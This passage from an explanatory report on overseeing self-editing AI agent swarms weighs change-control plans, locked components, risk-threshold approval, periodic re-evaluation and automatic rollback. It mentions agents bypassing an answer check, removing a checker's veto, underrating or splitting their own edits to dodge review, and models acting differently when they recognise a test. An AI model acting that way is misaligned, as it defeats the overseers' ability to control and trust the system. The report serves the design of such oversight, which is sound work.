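The FDA issued the current version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on 18 August 2025. An earlier final version dates from 4 December 2024, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities. The guidance therefore describes what the agency expects, and makers may propose another approach.

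If the bridge swarm needed such a plan, one entry might permit new wording in the searcher's instructions. The method would be a paired test on 500 fresh questions with verified traffic counts, and the impact assessment would cover whether more careful searching delays the answers. The swarm could then reword those instructions many times without new approval.

The plan would not cover a new agent that negotiates with data suppliers, because it does not describe one. A plan that allowed "any edit that passes the test" would describe how edits are checked but not what they will change, so nobody could assess their impact. The ordinary rules determine whether the maker has to submit a new application for a change outside the plan.

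Both models therefore work better for swarms that can make only a limited set of changes than for swarms that can write any role or rule. The European definition is more flexible about unforeseen but harmless changes, while under an American plan the maker can tell more clearly in advance whether a change needs fresh approval.

### Keeping some parts fixed

An overseer can prevent agents from editing some parts of the swarm. Good candidates are the acceptance gate, the log, the saved versions, and the channel through which agents alert people. This protection takes no reviewer time per edit and works however many edits the agents make. Without it, a single edit could remove the controls on all later ones, as when the chair of the bridge swarm takes away the checker's veto.

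Fixed parts can also preserve mistakes. If the overseer locks a list of trusted sources and one of them starts to publish estimates, the agents cannot remove it. Agents can get around a fixed rule without editing it, as Hwang and colleagues' GAIA swarm did when one agent took over the work and bypassed the answer check. The lock has to be technical, because an agent may ignore a written instruction not to edit a file. It seems best to fix few parts and give agents an easy way to request changes to them.

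### Approval above a risk threshold

Another option is for people to approve only the edits that seem risky. *HarnessX* lets the operator set the risk threshold, but its experiments never used this feature. Another article in the National Law Review proposes documented human approval before a model modifies itself, with closer supervision for more autonomous systems. It also suggests naming a senior person who is responsible for the system and has the authority to pause it, as American financial firms must for the automated systems they use.

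The main argument for a threshold is that reviewers have little time. If the bridge swarm makes an edit every five minutes, it makes 96 in an eight-hour day. Reviewing all of them at ten minutes each would take 16 hours, while reviewing only the riskiest tenth would take about an hour and a half.

But edits that score below the threshold take effect without review. If 2% of the edits are harmful and the risk score misses one in five of those, that lets through about two harmful edits a week. The agents should not set the score, because they may underrate their own edits or split a large change into small ones. Even if each edit is scored honestly, harm can build up over many edits that each fall below the threshold. Reviewers can also approve harmful edits, because they readily rely on the agents' explanations.

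Approval also slows useful changes. If an edit would raise accuracy from 70% to 75%, a three-day wait leads to about 14 wrong answers that the edit would have prevented. Delays get worse when edits arrive faster than people can review them. If ten arrive each day and reviewers have time for eight, the backlog after 20 working days is 40 edits, a full week's work. By then the swarm may have changed so much that the oldest edits no longer fit it. An approval should therefore name the version of the swarm it applies to, and the gate should test the edit again if the swarm has changed since.

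### Periodic re-evaluation

With periodic re-evaluation, the overseer tests the whole swarm at intervals, regardless of the individual edits. This can catch accumulated harm, undeclared changes in how the agents work together, and changes in the outside world. Schnurr suggests a version for the EU, in which a regulator or provider would periodically check whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. He adds that regulators should weigh this against the extra burden on companies.

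The workload is predictable, because the overseer decides how often to test and with how many questions. However, harm continues between tests. With monthly tests, a harmful edit would be in use for about two weeks on average before the overseer could detect it. A fast-changing swarm can also change a lot in a month, so it may be better to also test after every 20 edits.

A good test result is reassuring only if the swarm behaves the same way outside the test. The National Law Review article notes that advanced models can sometimes recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. Checking a random sample of real answers gives the overseer some protection against this.

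### Automatic return to the last approved version

A fixed program can also restore the swarm's last approved version when a measure leaves its permitted range. It acts at night and at weekends, when no reviewer is available, and can limit the damage before anyone understands the cause. The overseer can then investigate without pressure to keep a faulty swarm running.

False alarms are the main drawback. If a daily check has a 5% chance of going off when nothing is wrong, there is a 79% chance of at least one needless rollback in 30 days. Each would discard every edit since the last approval, including the good ones. A less sensitive check causes fewer false alarms but lets more harm through. An attacker who knows the trigger might also set it off to bring back an old version with a known weakness. Rollback can't undo emails already sent or payments already made, so the program should also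 stop outgoing emails and payments until a person has looked at the case.

A deadline can also trigger automatic return. The gate lets an edit take effect on trial, and the edit lapses after two weeks unless a person approves it. Useful changes start at once, and if reviewers fall behind, the swarm returns to a version that somebody has approved. But reviewers may approve edits unread as the deadline approaches, especially if users have come to depend on the changes.

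### A division of decisions for the bridge swarm

An overseer can combine these options based on what an edit makes possible and how easy its effects are to reverse. The length of the edit is a poor guide, since one line can give an agent permission to spend money.

| Change | Who decides, and when |
|---|---|
| New wording in an agent's instructions, or new notes on a teammate | The gate decides, and the next re-evaluation tests the result |
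| A second searcher, or a direct link from searcher to checker | The gate tests the whole swarm, and the edit lapses after two weeks unless a person approves it |
| A new or retrained model for any agent | A person decides after a full re-evaluation |
| A tool that can send email, spend money or publish | A person decides before the first use |
| The gate, the log, the saved versions, the limits on behaviour, or the agents' way of alerting people | Only the overseer can make the change |

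Under these rules, the overseer in the opening example would have had to decide whether to approve the change to the checker's model in April and the addition of the specialists in May. Each approval would have created a new version to fall back on. The limits on accuracy and warnings would have stayed where the overseer set them in March.
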